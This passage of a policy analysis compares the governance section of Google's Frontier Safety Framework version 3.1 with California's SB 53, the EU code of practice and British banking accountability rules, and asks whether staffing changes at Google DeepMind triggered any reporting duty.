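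### Testing version 3.1 against these rules

Google probably wrote the governance section of its Frontier Safety Framework with SB 53 and the EU's rules in mind. It added the section in April 2026, after SB 53 took effect and shortly before the EU could start enforcing its rules. The section's claim that Google has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" closely matches the eighth commitment in the European code.

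The section may satisfy California's SB 53 because it mentions reviews and escalation procedures, which are governance practices, and the law does not set a minimum level of detail. A strict regulator could still object that calling a structure "comprehensive" does not describe it.

The section looks too thin for the European code, because Google asserts that it has allocated the responsibilities without describing how. Google may still be complying with the code, since it may have given the AI Office a fuller version or a separate document. The section would fail under British banking rules because it doesn't assign anything to a person.

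If Google DeepMind had been a British bank in 2026, Kavukcuoglu would have needed a regulator's approval to run it. Ibrahim's new job would have required a revised statement of her responsibilities, showing whether she still answered for the RSC's work. Before the responsibility team moved to global affairs, the regulator could have asked which senior manager would be responsible for testing models afterwards, and whether that person could make the Gemini developers cooperate.

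The AI laws probably did not require Google to report any of this. None of the changes made the general wording of version 3.1 inaccurate. The European code does require a new assessment if a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence to the framework will be materially undermined. The responsibility team's fear of losing access to the developers comes close to such grounds, but Google makes the initial judgement, and it had already denied that its safety work would suffer.
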